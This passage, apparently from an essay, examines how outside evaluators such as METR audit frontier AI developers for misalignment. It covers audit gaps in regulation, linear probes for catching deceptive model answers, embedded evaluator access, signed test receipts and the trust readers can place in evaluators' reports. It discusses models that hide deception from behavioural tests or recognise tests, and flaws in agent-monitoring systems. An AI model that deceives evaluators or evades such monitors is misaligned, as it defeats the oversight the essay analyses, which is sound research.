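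For each of 21 laws, guidelines and frameworks, Seth and Sankarapu then judge how much access to a model the accepted evidence assumes, and how much access independent evaluators routinely get. Where evaluators get less, there is an "audit gap". All seven of their main cases had a gap, and California's SB 53 had one of the worst. Singapore's testing scheme did best, because ordinary tests can settle many of its claims.

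The argument's premises are not equally strong. The premise about identical records holds only for a model that hides perfectly. Testing 500 varied scenarios, as in the example above, will probably catch a model that slips once in a hundred. Behavioural tests can therefore rule out clumsy deceivers, which is useful while models are still clumsy, but they can't put an upper bound on the probability that a model is a skilled deceiver.

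The premise that regulators demand proof of these properties is weaker. Seth and Sankarapu infer what a law requires from the access its evidence "implicitly" assumes, and concede that a vendor may comply by vouching for itself or submitting documents. SB 53 replaced an earlier bill and dropped its requirement that outside parties assess safety. The problem with such laws may be less that they require impossible proof than that they accept paperwork for the grave risks they mention.

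Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. One tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity while it writes. In one study they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. If 1 answer in 10,000 were deceptive in real use, a million answers would include 100 deceptive ones. The probe would catch nearly all of them but also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so roughly 1 alarm in 100 would be real. Researchers also have to train a probe on examples of deception they already know about. Seth and Sankarapu agree that such methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap on their own.

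Their remaining premise is that evaluators lack the access to use such tools. They based this on the agreements of 2024 and 2025, excluding special one-off arrangements. One vendor has since given evaluators considerably more access.

### Evaluators with a desk at the vendor

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they still have no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries that its architecture could leak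 because evaluators may also work for other companies. The six are bound by agreements with Anthropic, and even METR colleagues who work with the company on other projects can't see their work.

Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material (Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026)).

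METR is the only evaluator with these terms. Anthropic's lowest tier of evaluators, which includes the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, does narrow reviews and needs the company's approval to publish. A middle tier gets more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

Even METR's terms with vendors have varied a great deal. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to OpenAI for a pilot in the summer. They found flaws in the company's system for monitoring its agents and gave OpenAI a 61-page report, but had agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws in its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

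| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pilot, July–August | Internal code, documents and some staff | Broad summary only. OpenAI could redact, and METR could not independently disclose the redactions |
| Anthropic, misalignment review, October | The internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact, but redacted nothing |
| Anthropic, review of automated research, November | Private risk report, internal data and staff interviews | Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |
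| Anthropic, embedded team, from October | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see | No veto. Anthropic can redact set categories, and METR can criticise the redactions |

Other vendors have made less specific promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House agreement on independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. President Trump presented it in late September as a voluntary accord that encouraged companies to partner with an outside auditor or evaluator. It did not specify who would pay the evaluators, what they could see or whom they would report to, as Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* points out. Any arrangement like those in the table would probably satisfy it.

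### Findings that expire, and tests with a receipt

In January 2026 Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels for audits of leading developers. The levels range from examining a system for a limited time to continuously verifying the company's claims with methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. A scheme like this would let readers quickly distinguish METR's October review of Anthropic from its embedded work there, because the two would get different grades.

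Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to carry expiry dates. METR published its October review 97 days after the date the risk report covered, and Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 less than three weeks later. Anthropic still rates the risk as "low", and thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees, but METR reviewed other models. Because METR's agreement depended on the limits of those models, it may be more useful for the finding to lapse when a new model passes a stated score on tests of the relevant skills than on a fixed date.

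Some claims can be checked without taking an auditor's word. In 2025 Christoph Schnabl and colleagues proposed "attestable audits", which use a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The vendor loads its model, and the auditor loads the test questions and the grading program. The hardware computes a hash of each, a short code that changes if the file does. It then runs the test and digitally signs the score and the hashes, and anyone can check the signature against the chip maker's key. If the vendor later serves customers from similar hardware, the customers can check that the model answering them has the same hash. The researchers built a working prototype with one of Meta's Llama models.

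This would prevent several problems that buyers of language models face. The vendor would never see the questions, so they couldn't leak into its training data. A vendor couldn't submit a specially tuned version for ranking and release another under the same name, and a silent change to the weights would show up at once. But a vendor could still run the test on 27 versions and publish the receipt with the best score, unless somebody kept a public log of every run. The signature proves only that the stated test ran on the stated model, so a safety claim may still be wrong if the test is poor or the model recognises it.

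### Is an evaluator's word worth more than the vendor's?

For most claims about misalignment, users therefore still depend on someone's judgement. An evaluator's report is testimony, just like the vendor's, so adding METR may seem only to give users a second party to trust.

The report is testimony, as the objection says, but testimony can be more or less informative. A verdict of "low risk" is useful evidence only if the speaker would probably have reached a different verdict had the risk been high. Suppose a user starts with a 10% suspicion that the risk is high, and that vendors and evaluators alike would report "low" 95% of the time when the risk is low. If a vendor would also report "low" 90% of the time when the risk is high, its verdict reduces the suspicion only to 9.5%. The same verdict from an evaluator that misses or conceals a high risk 60% of the time reduces it to 6.6%, and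 from one that does so 10% of the time, to 1.2%.

An evaluator's access, independence, funding and freedom to publish affect how often it would miss or conceal a problem. Its past record helps users estimate that rate.

Giving outside evaluators access can help even before they find anything. In July, Anthropic searched its records of cybersecurity tests and reported three break-ins. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026)). But six evaluators can read only a small part of what a vendor holds. Anthropic's wider search flagged 9.2 million transcripts for closer review, which six people would need about 25 years of working days to read at two minutes per transcript. Evaluators therefore have to rely on automated searches, and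 Anthropic used Claude to review Claude's flagged transcripts.

METR is most open to criticism over its independence. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't, because METR is too small, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the standards for accountants who audit companies would probably disqualify METR. Anthropic compares its scheme to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Unlike a bank, Anthropic can choose and dismiss its examiner.

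METR's reviews still have value. One would expect friends of a vendor's staff to soften their criticism, but METR's published criticism has been fairly harsh. The more serious worry is what would happen if a finding would stop Anthropic from launching a product. None of the published reviews appears to have stopped a launch.

METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. This arrangement may not last if every large vendor wants embedded evaluators. Donors would have to pay for many more staff, or the vendors would pay, as companies pay their accountants.

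Evaluators also depend on employees being willing to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

Freedom to publish matters most for the objection about testimony, because readers need to trust an evaluator much less when the evidence is published. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, makes this case in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Outside scientists would still have to trust evaluators not to lie about what they saw, but could judge for themselves what it means. They could also tell good evaluators from lenient ones, which is hard if all evaluators publish only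 verdicts.

METR's November work on how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research fell well short of that. METR could publish its overall conclusions, but Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, METR concedes that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). The second reason is serious, and it means that a responsible vendor should perhaps often withhold the evidence users most need to see, which leaves users having to trust an evaluator's judgement of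 it.

A record of correct judgments would help users decide how far to extend that trust, but such a record builds slowly when the judgments are about catastrophes. METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusions at least four times, beginning with METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), and no catastrophe has followed. Four correct judgments out of four are consistent with a failure rate as high as 53%, and some of the four may have been wrong, since a wrong judgment usually goes unnoticed. If the true risk had been 5% when METR agreed that it was low, no catastrophe would have followed 19 times in 20.

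METR's smaller findings are easier to check. Anthropic could look at its survey to see whether it had miscounted an answer, and OpenAI patched the monitoring flaws METR found. Such findings show that METR looks carefully and reports what it sees.

METR's criticisms are also more credible than its reassurances because METR needs the vendor's goodwill to keep its access. It therefore has some motive to be lenient and none to exaggerate a fault that the vendor can easily disprove. A user who reads the October review should give more weight to its statement that Anthropic's monitoring is weaker than it looks than to its best guess that the risk was low.
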